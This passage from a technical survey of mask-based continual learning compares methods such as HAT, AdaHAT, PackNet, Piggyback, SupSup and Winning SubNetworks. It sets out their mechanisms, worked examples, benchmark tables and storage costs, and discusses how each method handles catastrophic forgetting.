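| EWC | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.25 | 0.03 |
| Only the output heads learn after task 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| No defence | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.66 | 0.03 |

Serrà and colleagues describe the step from −0.11 to −0.06 as a 45% reduction in forgetting. This is slightly odd, because progressive networks and PathNet never forget. Their shortfall comes from learning the tasks less well, which the forgetting ratio does not distinguish from forgetting them. Progressive networks are already at −0.10 after a single task, when there is nothing to forget. Their columns have to be narrow from the start to stay within 7.1 million parameters. Rusu and colleagues designed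 the method to grow, so the fixed budget puts it at a disadvantage.

The comparison is still useful because narrow frozen columns are the closest thing in this experiment to a small separate network for each task, the baseline that any gating method with task labels should beat. HAT beats them at equal size by a margin several times larger than the variation between runs. Its lead over PathNet is less certain because PathNet's results vary so widely that a few bad runs probably account for much of its average.

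HAT also trained quickly. All eight tasks took 2.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.4 hours for the network with no protection against forgetting, 3.9 for EWC, 4.5 for PathNet and 6.0 for progressive networks.

### CIFAR, MNIST and the two settings

A second experiment split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes each. After all ten tasks, HAT scored −0.09, EWC −0.18, progressive networks −0.21, the undefended network −0.30 and PathNet −0.35. HAT again ranked first, but the order of the baselines changed, and PathNet did worse than the undefended network.

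On ten tasks of permuted MNIST, HAT reached 98.6% accuracy with 5.8 million parameters, compared with published figures of 97.1% for SI and 96.9% for EWC at the same size. With 0.7 million parameters, HAT still reached 97.4%. With 0.1 million, HAT reached 91.6%, EWC 88.2% and SI 86.0%. Some of HAT's lead may come from the task label. An SI network that Masse and colleagues trained without a task signal reached 97.0% after ten tasks, almost the same as the published SI figure, and adding a signal improved SI considerably on longer sequences. On a two-task split of MNIST, with the digits 0–4 first and 5–9 second, HAT averaged 99.0%, compared with 94.9% for the best earlier result.

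HAT has two hyperparameters, s_max and c. A low s_max leaves the gates soft, so old weights can still change and the network forgets more. A high s_max protects old tasks but can make new ones harder to learn. A low c lets a task use more units than it needs, and a high c leaves it with too few. Serrà and colleagues found that s_max between 25 and 800 and c between 0.1 and 2.5 gave reasonable results, and used 400 and 0.75 by default. They checked this on one order of the eight tasks, which is weak evidence that the ranges also work for longer sequences.

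### How much of the network a task takes

The masks provide a direct measure of how much capacity is in use. After each task, the factor min(A_out, A_in) can be rounded to 0 or 1 for every weight, and the fraction of ones is the share of the network that is locked. Comparing the masks of two tasks in the same way gives the percentage of the first task's weights that the second reuses. Serrà and colleagues tracked both measures through the eight tasks, and could also see how much of each layer a task occupied.

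A separate experiment trained HAT on one task at a time to measure how small a subnetwork is enough for each task. It used a stronger penalty (c = 1.5) and started with positive embeddings so that every unit began open.

| Task | Accuracy, full network (%) | Accuracy, compressed (%) | Weights kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 21.4 |
| Faces | 82.7 | 82.3 | 21.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9 | 80.8 | 13.9 |
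| Printed letters | 90.9 | 91.5 | 5.7 |
| House numbers | 94.2 | 93.8 | 3.1 |
| Traffic signs | 97.5 | 98.1 | 2.9 |
| Clothing | 92.4 | 91.9 | 2.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.5 | 99.4 | 1.2 |

Only CIFAR-100 lost much accuracy. Although the last column adds up to only 71.5%, the eight tasks must share units to fit in one network at these sizes, because the gates act on whole units. A task that keeps 13.9% of the weights between two layers needs about 37% of the units in each, since 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.139. If each task spreads its units evenly over the layers, the eight tasks together need more than twice the units the network has. It therefore matters that HAT does not penalize a task for reusing units from earlier tasks.

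### What breaks in practice

Serrà and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent, but many later users have preferred optimisers with momentum or weight decay, which can change weights that HAT has locked.

With momentum, each step combines the current gradient with earlier ones, so a weight frozen at a task switch keeps drifting in its old direction. At the usual momentum setting of 0.9, the leftover steps can add up to nine times the last step before the switch. This drift happens only once per switch, and resetting the optimiser prevents it. The PyPI page for *HAT-CL*, a popular HAT library, recommends this reset.

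Weight decay does more damage because it never stops. It pulls every weight towards zero at every step:

θ ← θ − η(g′ + λθ)

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. For a locked weight g′ is zero, but the weight still shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.00035, that is less than two thousandths of a percent per step. Over 100 epochs of 50,000 images in batches of 64, the weight nevertheless loses about three quarters of its value. According to PyPI's *HAT (Hard Attention to the Task) Modules for Continual Learning*, the documentation of an early version of the library, the trouble is that the optimiser adds the decay term after HAT has already edited the gradient. The library's users simply have to do without weight decay.

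Duan (2023) presents the library in *HAT-CL*. In the original code, users had to wire the masks into each layer and edit the gradients by hand after every backward pass, which is error-prone in a large network. HAT-CL builds the masks into ready-made layers and edits the gradients automatically. It also gives every task its own normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, for instance, rescales each unit's output using running averages of past data, which HAT's mask cannot protect because they change without any gradient.

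Duan trained a residual network (a deep image network with shortcut connections) this way on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks. Accuracy on the first task was 99.65% both when the network first learned it and after it had learned all five, and accuracy on the other tasks was equally stable. Duan then reset the weights that only the first task used. Accuracy on that task fell to 50%, which is chance for two classes, while accuracy on the other four did not change.

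Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, got a very different result with a residual network on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks. They report that HAT lost an average of 46 points on earlier tasks, almost as much as a network with no defence against forgetting. The exact figure is doubtful, because it would mean that HAT had first learned the tasks about as well as the undefended network, yet in the same results HAT is nearly 19 points behind networks trained on each task alone. They do not identify a cause, but normalisation layers shared by all tasks could produce such a loss.

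#### Gates that close too early

Initialisation is another weak point. Serrà and colleagues drew the embeddings from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With s_max = 400, these initial values alone would put about 99% of the gates within 1% of fully open or fully closed at the end of an epoch, with half of all gates closed.

Duan describes how a network can lose a useful unit while learning its gates. Suppose a unit computes something useful, but its outgoing weight starts with the wrong sign. At first the unit makes the error worse, so training pushes its gate towards zero. The nearly closed gate then blocks the gradient that would have corrected the weight. Unlike a large network, a small one may not have enough other units to compensate.

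HAT-CL starts all embeddings at 1 and replaces the rising scale with a cosine curve:

s = (s_max/2) · [1 + cos(2πp)]

where p runs from 0 to 1 over the epoch. The scale starts high, so the gates are open and fixed while the weights learn. In the middle of the epoch it drops to near zero and the gates learn too. Then it rises again, and the weights adjust to gates that are nearly binary. Duan compared the two schemes on a tiny network with five inputs, of which three were useful, and counted the batches until the gates matched the inputs' usefulness. Over 100 networks the average was 338.5 batches for the original scheme and 25 for the new one.

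This is a toy problem, and Serrà and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. Embeddings that started out mostly positive gave them competitive results but did worse than the normal draw. They kept the rising scale, however, so the cosine curve may be why the open start works here. Network size may also matter.

Duan also changed the penalty. HAT-CL computes R separately for each layer and penalizes only the part above a quota of 1/T, where T is the total number of tasks. Each task can thus use up to 1/T of the remaining unused units without penalty, so ten tasks that each used their full quota would leave about 35% of every layer unused. The designer also has to know T in advance.

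Long sequences remained difficult. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) reports on a 2023 competition in which networks learned from 50 batches of photographs in turn, with recurring classes and no batch label at test time. The paper describes the original HAT as slow and sensitive to its settings when there are many batches. One team, *xduan7*, used HAT-CL in the first round, but for the final it dropped the masks and trained separate copies of the network on each batch, which gave higher accuracy.

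### AdaHAT: letting locked weights move a little

Wang and colleagues studied what happens after HAT runs out of units. They trained it on 50 permuted MNIST tasks, using a network with three hidden layers of 256, 100 and 64 units. HAT did slightly better than competing methods up to about the eighth task, then declined steeply because nearly all of its weights were locked.

This happened early because they used c = 0.1, the weakest penalty in the workable range, and trained for only two epochs per task. If training barely moves the embeddings from their random start, each task takes up about half of the remaining unused units. After eight tasks, only 1 unit in 256 would be unused and about 99% of the weights between hidden layers would be locked, which fits the observed turning point. With 2,000 units per layer and more training, Masse and colleagues got 93.0% from HAT after 100 such tasks.

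AdaHAT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the hard lock with a very small learning rate. It counts how many earlier tasks have used each unit. For each weight, let N be the smaller of the counts at its two ends. AdaHAT multiplies the weight's gradient by

r / (N + r), where r = α / (R + ε).

R is HAT's penalty term, α is 10⁻⁶ and ε is 0.1. An unused weight has N = 0 and a factor of 1, so it learns freely. A weight that one earlier task uses gets a factor of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ when the new task opens half of the unused units (R = 0.5), and 10⁻⁵ when it opens none. If ten earlier tasks use the weight, the factor is ten times smaller. Old weights therefore become easier to change as the network fills up, especially those that the fewest tasks depend on.

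The table shows results after 20 tasks of permuted MNIST. The third column is the average change in accuracy on a task since the network learned it. The last column compares accuracy just after learning a task with that of a new network trained only on that task.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Change since learning (points) | Learning compared with a fresh network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 67.6 | −0.1 | −30.5 |
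| AdaHAT | 79.9 | −14.7 | −2.5 |
| HAT with no lock on old weights | 48.8 | −49.7 | −3.1 |
| EWC | 52.3 | −42.0 | −8.9 |

HAT retained what it had learned but could hardly learn the later tasks. AdaHAT scored about 15 points lower than HAT on old tasks and 28 points higher on new ones. On the 20-task CIFAR-100 sequence, AdaHAT's forgetting ratio was −0.62 and HAT's was −0.75, so both were closer to guessing (−1) than to joint training (0).

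Wang and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A constant factor, such as a hundred-thousandth, mostly cancels out in this division unless it makes the gradients so small that a tiny constant in Adam's formula dominates the divisor. The best value of α may therefore depend heavily on the optimiser.

To test whether the counts and the penalty term matter, Wang and colleagues also gave all locked weights the same fixed factor of 10⁻⁶. Mean accuracy was 68.1%, no real improvement on HAT, and they conclude that small updates help only with proper guidance. But AdaHAT's factor can rise to 10⁻⁵, ten times the fixed one, so part of its advantage could come from larger updates. A fixed factor of 10⁻⁵ would be a fairer control. Two partial versions of AdaHAT, one without the counts and one without the penalty term, provide better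 evidence that both matter. Each beat HAT on the 50-task sequence but fell short of the full method.

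## Masks over individual weights

HAT and XdG switch whole units on or off. Weight-level masks act on individual connections, so one unit can serve many tasks, using a different set of incoming weights for each. PackNet and Winning SubNetworks train the weights and reserve some of them permanently for each task, so free weights eventually run out. Piggyback, SupSup and modulating masks keep the weights fixed and learn only which ones to switch off. They can keep adding tasks, but their accuracy depends heavily on the fixed weights they start with.

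### PackNet: train, prune, retrain, freeze

Large networks contain many weights that they hardly need. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, use this slack to fit several tasks into one network. For each task they repeat four steps:

1. Train all the free weights on the task. Weights that earlier tasks have claimed take part in the computation but stay fixed.
2. In every layer, sort the newly trained weights by absolute value and set the smallest 50% or 75% to zero.
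3. Retrain the surviving weights on the same task, usually for half as many epochs, to recover the accuracy that pruning cost.
4. Freeze the survivors. The zeroed weights are now free for the next task.

If a filter has 25 weights, pruning 60% of them after task 1 frees 15 and leaves 10, which are then frozen. Training on task 2 uses all 25 weights but updates only the 15 free ones. Pruning a third of those 15 leaves 10 weights for task 2 and frees 5 for task 3. When the network is used for task 1 again, the mask enables only the first 10 weights, so the filter is exactly what it was before task 2 began. The mask for task 2 enables 20 weights, the 10 from task 1 and the 10 kept for task 2.

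Weight-level masks don't cover biases or normalisation layers. Mallya and Lazebnik freeze both after the first round, including the running averages that caused trouble for HAT. Separate biases for each task made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

Their main experiment started from VGG-16, an image network with about 134 million weights below its output layer, already trained on ImageNet. They added three tasks, each with its own output layer: telling apart 200 species of birds, 196 models of cars and 102 kinds of flowers. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over all six orders of the three added tasks. The second column gives the error when only a new output layer is trained. The separate networks also started from the ImageNet weights.

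| Task | Output layer only | PackNet, 50% of ImageNet weights pruned | PackNet, 75% of ImageNet weights pruned | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 29.33 | 30.87 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 25.72 | 24.95 | 22.57 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 18.08 | 15.75 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 10.09 | 9.75 | 8.65 |

PackNet closes most of the accuracy gap between training only a new output layer and training a separate network for each task, but it doesn't match separate networks on any of the four tasks. Pruning more of the ImageNet weights helps the later tasks but lowers accuracy on ImageNet. That loss is at least known before the later tasks are trained, because accuracy on a task cannot change once its weights are frozen.

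#### Why the order matters

After the first 50% pruning, 67 million weights are free. If each added task keeps a quarter of the weights it trains, the first uses 16.75 million and leaves about 50 million, and the second uses nearly 13 million and leaves about 37 million. At a fixed pruning rate, the number of free weights never quite reaches zero, but each task has only three quarters as many as the one before.

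Adding a task even one or two places later raises its error. Mallya and Lazebnik measured an error on cars of 16.00% when they added that task first, 18.34% when they added it second and 19.91% when they added it third. Over the three datasets, moving a task from first to third place raised its error by about 3 points. They suggest starting with the hardest or least related task, which is possible only if the tasks are known beforehand.

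Pruning more of each task's weights would leave free weights for more tasks. Pruning 90% of a new task's weights and retraining raised the error on birds from 24.13% without pruning to 24.72%. The error rose from 15.75% to 17.84% on cars and from 8.96% to 9.48% on flowers. Each task then kept 5% of the network. If each successive task kept 10% of the weights still free, 35% of the initially free weights would remain free after ten tasks.

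### Piggyback: learning only the mask

In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) froze the weights of a pretrained network and, for each new task, trained only a binary mask over those weights and a new output layer. The masks can turn a unit's incoming weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1) into (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0) for one task and (0, 0.9, −0.5, 1) for another.

Each weight w has a trainable number, its score s. The gate m is

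m = 1 if s ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

where the threshold τ is 0.005. All scores start at 0.01, so every gate is open at first and training begins with the intact pretrained network. Starting with half the gates closed at random did not work very well.

#### The straight-through estimator

A threshold causes the same difficulty that led Serrà and colleagues to use a steepening sigmoid in HAT. By the chain rule, the gradient for the score is

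∂L/∂s = ∂L/∂m · ∂m/∂s

and the last factor is zero except at the threshold itself. The straight-through estimator simply replaces that factor with 1. The network uses the hard threshold when it computes its output, but training treats the threshold as if it passed the score through unchanged. The score's update is therefore

s ← s − η · δ · w · x

where δ is the error signal at the receiving unit, x is the input that the weight carries and η is the learning rate.

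Suppose the unit above has a linear output and receives the inputs (1, 1, 1, 2). With all gates open, it computes 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If the target is 0.5 and the loss is half the squared error, δ is 2. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 0.002.

| Weight | Input | Gradient, δ · w · x | Score before | Score after | Gate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0096 | open |
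| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.0064 | open |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.01 | 0.0120 | open |
| 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | closed |

The fourth gate has closed, and the output is now 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.5, as required. No weight has changed.

The gradient doesn't contain m, so training still updates the score of a closed gate. If the next example had the same inputs but a target of 2.5, δ would be −2, the fourth gradient would be −4, and the score would rise back to 0.010, reopening the gate.

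The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while the gate jumps from 1 to 0. With a learning rate of 0.003, the second gate would have closed too, and the output would have overshot to −0.4. Mallya and colleagues note that earlier work on networks with binary weights found that such errors cancel out over many steps.

Because of the factor w, layers with larger weights get larger score gradients. Adam evens out these differences, and combining it with the constant starting score gave about 2 points more accuracy than the alternatives they tried. After training, they discard the scores and keep only the mask, which takes one bit per weight.

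#### Results on a pretrained backbone

Mallya and colleagues compared Piggyback with PackNet on VGG-16, using the same three tasks plus two whose images look less like ImageNet's: naming the artist of a painting and recognising hand-drawn sketches. They added the tasks to PackNet once in the order of the table and once in reverse. The figures are error rates in percent. The baselines differ slightly from those in the PackNet paper, where training was shorter.

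| Task | PackNet, birds first | PackNet, sketches first | Piggyback | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 22.30 | 29.69 | 20.99 | 21.30 |
| Cars | 15.81 | 21.66 | 11.87 | 12.49 |
| Flowers | 10.33 | 10.25 | 7.19 | 7.35 |
| Paintings | 32.80 | 31.48 | 29.91 | 29.84 |
| Sketches | 28.62 | 24.88 | 22.70 | 23.54 |

Piggyback did slightly better than separate networks on four of the five tasks, and its error on ImageNet stayed at 28.42% because the original network was kept. Task order doesn't affect Piggyback's results, since each task's mask is trained independently. By contrast, PackNet's error on birds was over 7 percentage points higher when birds came last. Its error on flowers, which came third in both orders, hardly changed.

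Surprisingly, switching weights off matched retraining all of them. Mallya and colleagues suggest that the restriction acts as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting chance features of a small training set. The masks switched off relatively few weights: 4.5% for flowers, 14% for birds, 17% for cars and 34% for paintings. For birds and flowers, most of these weights were in the later layers, and the early layers stayed nearly intact.

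They also tried ternary masks, which can keep a weight, remove it, or flip its sign. The results did not differ significantly from those with binary masks.

Piggyback's advantage over separate networks did not extend to deeper architectures. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, its error was 10.38% on cars and 28.67% on paintings, compared with 8.17% and 24.40% for separate networks. This was partly because the normalisation layers were still set for ImageNet photographs. Giving the paintings task its own normalisation parameters reduced its error to 25.92%.

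#### What happens on a worse backbone

Piggyback can only use features that the backbone already has or that removing weights can produce. To measure how much this matters, Mallya and colleagues trained masks on three versions of ResNet-50: one pretrained on ImageNet, one pretrained on Places365 (1.8 million photographs of scenes such as beaches and bedrooms), and one with random weights. The table gives error rates in percent.

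| Task | ImageNet backbone | Places365 backbone | Random backbone | Separate networks, from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 18.41 | 28.50 | 66.24 | 17.17 |
| Cars | 10.38 | 13.70 | 77.79 | 8.17 |
| Flowers | 5.23 | 10.92 | 71.17 | 3.44 |

The network trained on Places365 was a worse starting point than the one trained on ImageNet for every added task. Places365 has more images than ImageNet but far fewer classes, all of them scenes. The random backbone's error was much lower than the roughly 99% expected from guessing on these tasks, but still far too high for practical use.

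The other limitation is that added tasks can't help each other. A mask for cars gains nothing from an earlier mask for trucks, because both use only what the backbone originally learned. PackNet does let later tasks reuse features from earlier ones, since each new task builds on all the weights already frozen.

### SupSup: masks on random weights

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) got much better results from random weights in *Supermasks in Superposition*. Their method, SupSup, randomly sets every weight in a layer to either +c or −c, where c is a constant for that layer. A layer with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, and earlier research had found that some of the subnetworks they produce perform well without weight training. SupSup searches for one such subnetwork per task. On the image benchmarks below, it keeps a set percentage of each layer's weights, those with the highest scores,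 instead of using a threshold. The scores are again trained with the straight-through estimator.

On ImageNet split into 100 tasks of ten classes, SupSup averaged 89.58% accuracy with a ResNet-50, while separately trained networks averaged 92.55%. BatchEnsemble, which trains weights on the first task and then learns only a simple rescaling of them for each later one, reached 81.50%. Storing the separate networks would take about 10 gigabytes, while SupSup's masks take 0.2. These tasks are easier than the ones on which Piggyback's random backbone failed, because they have ten classes instead of 100 to 200 and several times as many images per class. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict.

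SupSup can also use what it learned on earlier tasks to learn a new one. Wortsman and colleagues started each new task's scores from the average of all earlier masks instead of at random. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes, this raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.66%, about the same as separately trained networks (91.62%). Training for 50 epochs from the averaged masks also gave better results than training for 100 epochs from a random start.

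#### Inferring the task from the output's entropy

The methods so far need a task label to pick the right mask. Wortsman and colleagues found a way to do without one at test time. They assume that the right mask gives a confident answer and the wrong ones do not. Confidence can be measured by entropy,

H = −Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p that the network assigns to the possible answers. If ten answers are equally likely, H is 2.30 (with natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, H is 0.50.

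Trying every mask in turn and keeping the one with the lowest entropy would work, but 2,500 tasks would need 2,500 passes through the network. SupSup instead mixes all k masks into one:

mixed mask = Σᵢ αᵢMᵢ, with every αᵢ = 1/k at first

The network processes the image once with this blend, which is real-valued even though each mask is binary. One backward pass then gives the derivative of H with respect to every αᵢ. SupSup picks the mask with the most negative derivative, because increasing its share would lower the entropy fastest. If three masks have derivatives of 0.1, −1.5 and −0.2, it picks the second and applies it alone to classify the image. A slower version discards the worse half of the masks and recomputes the derivatives for the rest, repeating for about log₂ k rounds until one remains.

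On permuted MNIST, the single-step version of SupSup classified 93.45% of digits correctly after training on 2,500 shuffles, using single images with no task label. Separate networks given task labels reached 94.71%. A wrong guess at the task counted as a wrong answer, so this amounts to choosing among 25,000 classes. In the same class-incremental setting, EWC and SI scored only about 34% and 29% on ten shuffles.

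Adding output units that no task uses for its answers made wrong masks easier to tell from the correct one. Training each mask lowers the values of these extra units on that task's data. Masks trained on other tasks don't get this training for the image being classified. With 250 tasks and two hidden layers of 1,024 units, raising the number of outputs from 25 to 100 increased accuracy from 57.0% to 92.8%.

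SupSup can also train without task labels. If the derivatives are nearly equal, no existing mask is a clearly better match than the others, so it creates a new one. With this rule, accuracy was still 93.45% after 2,000 tasks.

Shuffled digits are an easier case, though, because each shuffle looks completely different from the others. Wortsman and colleagues also tested 36 tasks in which the digits were rotated in steps of only 10 degrees, and reached 96.13% using the slower search and a batch of 128 images from the same task. They report that task inference fails on harder and less uniform problems, where networks can be overconfident under the wrong mask. They give no label-free results for the ImageNet or CIFAR-100 tasks.

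### Modulating masks: building new masks from old ones

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, later tasks often need skills from earlier ones. Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks*, therefore added a way to reuse old masks. As in SupSup, the backbone is random and fixed. For task k + 1, each layer's scores are a weighted sum of the scores from all earlier tasks and a new random set:

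S = β₁S₁ + … + βₖSₖ + βₖ₊₁Sₖ₊₁

The coefficients β are positive and sum to 1. A threshold at zero then turns S into a binary mask. Suppose a weight had scores of 0.6 and −0.3 in two earlier tasks and has a new random score of −0.1. With equal coefficients, the weighted sum is about 0.07, so the weight's gate starts open.

Training changes only the new scores and the coefficients, not the earlier tasks' scores. When the task is finished, the agent stores the sum as that task's scores. Because the method combines scores rather than finished masks, it needs the real-valued scores that Piggyback discards.

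With equal coefficients, the new scores count for less as tasks accumulate. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues also tested a balanced version in which the new scores start with half the total weight and the old ones share the other half.

The clearest result comes from the CT-graph, a branching maze of images with a reward at the end of just one path. Agents trained on eight mazes of increasing depth. In the deepest, an agent moving at random would find the reward about once in 177,000 episodes, so learning from scratch is practically hopeless.

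| Method | Outcome on the eight mazes | Total reward over all evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| EWC with separate output heads | learned the first four | 540 |
| Independent masks | did not learn all eight | 533 |
| Combined masks, balanced start | learned the fifth and sixth only partly | 644 |
| Combined masks, equal start | learned all eight | 720 |

Independent masks did no better than EWC here, so the gain comes from combining masks rather than from masking itself. The balanced version explores more at the start of a task, which probably hurts when random exploration almost never finds a reward. On mazes of constant depth, where rewards are easier to find, the balanced version did slightly better than the equal version.

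Reuse matters less when tasks have little in common. On six visually very different video games, combined masks scored 12,378 on unseen levels and independent masks scored 12,222, a negligible difference given the spread between runs. CLEAR, a replay method, scored much lower, at 8,448. On one sequence of 12 mazes, EWC did about as well as the best masks, with a total of 1,565 against 1,558. On robot-control tasks with continuous actions, binary masks performed poorly, and the researchers switched to real-valued ones.

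Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which task it faces. Their method stores another set of scores or masks for each task. They suggest capping the number of sets and learning later tasks only as combinations of those already stored.

### Winning SubNetworks: learned masks over trained weights

PackNet selects weights by magnitude after training, and each new task has to use all the weights kept for earlier tasks, even those that don't help. *Forget-free Continual Learning with Winning Subnetworks* (Kang, Mina and colleagues, 2022) replaces the pruning step with learned scores, so a new task can reuse some old weights and leave out others.

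Every weight θ has a score s, and M marks the weights that any earlier task has claimed. For each batch of data, the method does the following:

1. In every layer, open the c% of weights with the highest scores. This gives the current mask m.
2. Compute the loss with the masked weights, θ · m.
3. Update only the unclaimed weights: θ ← θ − η · (∂L/∂θ) · (1 − M).
4. Update all the scores with the straight-through estimator: s ← s − η · ∂L/∂s.

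At the end of the task, the weights in m join M and stay frozen. Their scores remain trainable, so a later task can leave a frozen weight out of its own mask without affecting the earlier task that uses it. The method has no separate round of pruning and retraining.

Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) compared this method with PackNet and SupSup in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks*. The table gives mean accuracy in percent with task labels, and the best value of c in brackets. A dash marks a missing baseline.

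| Benchmark | Tasks | PackNet | SupSup | Winning SubNetworks | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image datasets | 5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 93.4 (50%) | 93.4 |
| Permuted MNIST | 10 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 96.4 (30%) | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-100, related classes grouped | 20 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 61.8 (50%) | – |
| TinyImageNet | 40 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 72.0 (10%) | – |
| Rotated handwritten characters | 100 | 30.7 | 58.1 | 87.3 (5%) | 82.1 |

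On the three shorter sequences, the method performs about as well as SupSup, and choosing the best of six values of c could account for the difference. On the two longest, it performs much better and the choice of c matters much less. Even its worst setting scored 67.2% on TinyImageNet and 79.0% on the characters. It also beat separate networks on the characters, which suggests that learning some tasks helps with others, although that baseline comes from a different paper.

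Kang and colleagues attribute PackNet's collapse on the character tasks to a failure to reuse earlier weights, but PackNet reuses all of them. A more likely cause is that 100 tasks left it with hardly any free weights.

Winning SubNetworks used up its supply of weights much more slowly. The paper reports a capacity figure that adds the share of weights in use to the size of the compressed masks. Without the masks, the 100 character tasks, which used 5% of the weights each, together took up only about 11% of the network. Independent random masks of that size would have covered over 99%. For the 40 TinyImageNet tasks, at 10% each, the share is about 21%. Some of this overlap probably arises because the scores carry over between tasks, so each new mask starts out as the previous one. But accuracy also depends on the reused weights. When Kang and colleagues removed them from the finished TinyImageNet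 masks, accuracy dropped severely, most of all when the weights were in the first convolutional layer.

However, knowledge transfers only from earlier tasks to later ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise Winning SubNetworks for this in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*. The limitation is a direct result of freezing, which prevents later training from changing an old task's weights for better or worse.

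A large c still leaves few weights free for later tasks. At 70%, ten permuted MNIST tasks used nearly all of the network's weights. The update rules still work when every weight is frozen, because the scores can still change. From then on, the method works like Piggyback with a backbone trained on the earlier tasks.

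## Units or weights: what the choice changes

Every unit-level mask is also a weight-level mask, but very few weight-level masks can come from gating units. Take two neighbouring layers with binary gates, aⱼ on each sending unit and bᵢ on each receiving unit. The weight between units j and i matters only if both are open, so gating the units amounts to giving that weight the gate

mᵢⱼ = bᵢ · aⱼ

Together, these products form the outer product of the two lists of gates, which limits the masks that unit gates can produce. With two sending units (L1 and L2) and two receiving units (U1 and U2), for example, a weight-level mask can keep L1 → U1 and L2 → U2 and close the two crossing weights. Unit gates can't, because keeping both weights means opening all four units, which also opens the crossing weights. Unit gates can produce 10 of the 16 possible masks over these four weights.

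The gap widens quickly with layer size. A layer that connects 2,048 units to 2,048 others has 4,096 unit gates and 4,194,304 weights, so there are 2^4,096 settings of the unit gates and 2^4,194,304 weight masks. If a task opens half the units on each side, it uses 1,024 × 1,024 weights, a quarter of the total, and half the output units keep 1,024 inputs each while the rest keep none. A weight mask can open the same number of weights but spread them so that every output unit keeps about 512 inputs.

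The same identity holds for real-valued gates. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, use it to avoid building a separate weight matrix for each task:

(W ∘ baᵀ)x = b ∘ (W(a ∘ x))

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The left side rescales four million weights, while the right side rescales only 4,096 activities and gives the same result.

### What a mask can express

The restriction to outer products is most limiting when the weights are fixed. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any given network with bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network of twice the depth has, with high probability, a weight-level mask that makes it closely approximate the given network.

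Their construction imitates one unit at a time. For each input, it finds a hidden unit whose random weight from that input is close to the right value, and closes that unit's other incoming weights. A second hidden unit does the same for negative values of the input, which the first would cut to zero. Unit gates can't do this, because opening a hidden unit keeps all its random incoming weights. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues show that choosing whole units is only about as powerful as leaving the hidden weights random and training the output layer.

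Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, quantify the difference. To imitate a single unit to within an error ε by removing whole units, the random hidden layer must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. If individual weights can be removed, growth in proportion to log(1/ε) is enough. Reducing the error to a hundredth therefore takes a hundred times as many units when whole units are removed, but only a modest addition when individual weights are.

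These theorems concern which masks exist, not how to find them, and Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best weight-level mask. The theorems also assume fixed random weights, as in SupSup. HAT and XdG train the weights inside the mask, so training can move a free weight towards zero if the task doesn't need it. Once a weight is locked, training can no longer change it, so a new task that opens the two units it connects has to accept it, whereas Winning SubNetworks can leave that weight out.

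### Storage per task

For the 2,048-by-2,048 layer, a binary unit-level mask takes 512 bytes and a weight-level mask takes 512 kilobytes. Masana, Tuytelaars and van de Weijer, in *Ternary Feature Masks*, count weights and units ("features") in four common image networks, leaving out the output layers:

| Network | Weights | Units | Weights per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59,956 | 226 | 265 |
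| AlexNet | 54,547,712 | 9,344 | 5,838 |
| VGG | 119,579,904 | 10,880 | 10,991 |
| ResNet-50 | 19,330,304 | 22,720 | 851 |

Weight-level masks are still small next to a copy of the network. A weight normally takes 32 bits, so a mask with one bit per weight adds about 3% per task. For Piggyback on VGG-16, Mallya and colleagues report 621 megabytes for ImageNet plus five added tasks, including 537 for the backbone. Six separate networks would take 3,222 megabytes. On a benchmark of ten tasks, Piggyback needed 1.28 times the storage of a single network.

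PackNet needs less mask storage because later tasks use every weight assigned to earlier ones. It only has to record which task each weight was assigned to, which for N tasks takes about log₂ N bits per weight instead of one bit per task. Mallya and Lazebnik estimate that, on the same 537-megabyte network, the masks add about 17 megabytes for one added task and 34 for three. With five added tasks, the network and masks together take 587 megabytes. At 100 added tasks, the masks would take about 22% of the size of the network for PackNet and over 300% for Piggyback, although PackNet would have few free weights left by then. These figures assume ideal storage; in practice, Mallya and Lazebnik stored each mask entry in a full byte because their software lacked a smaller type.

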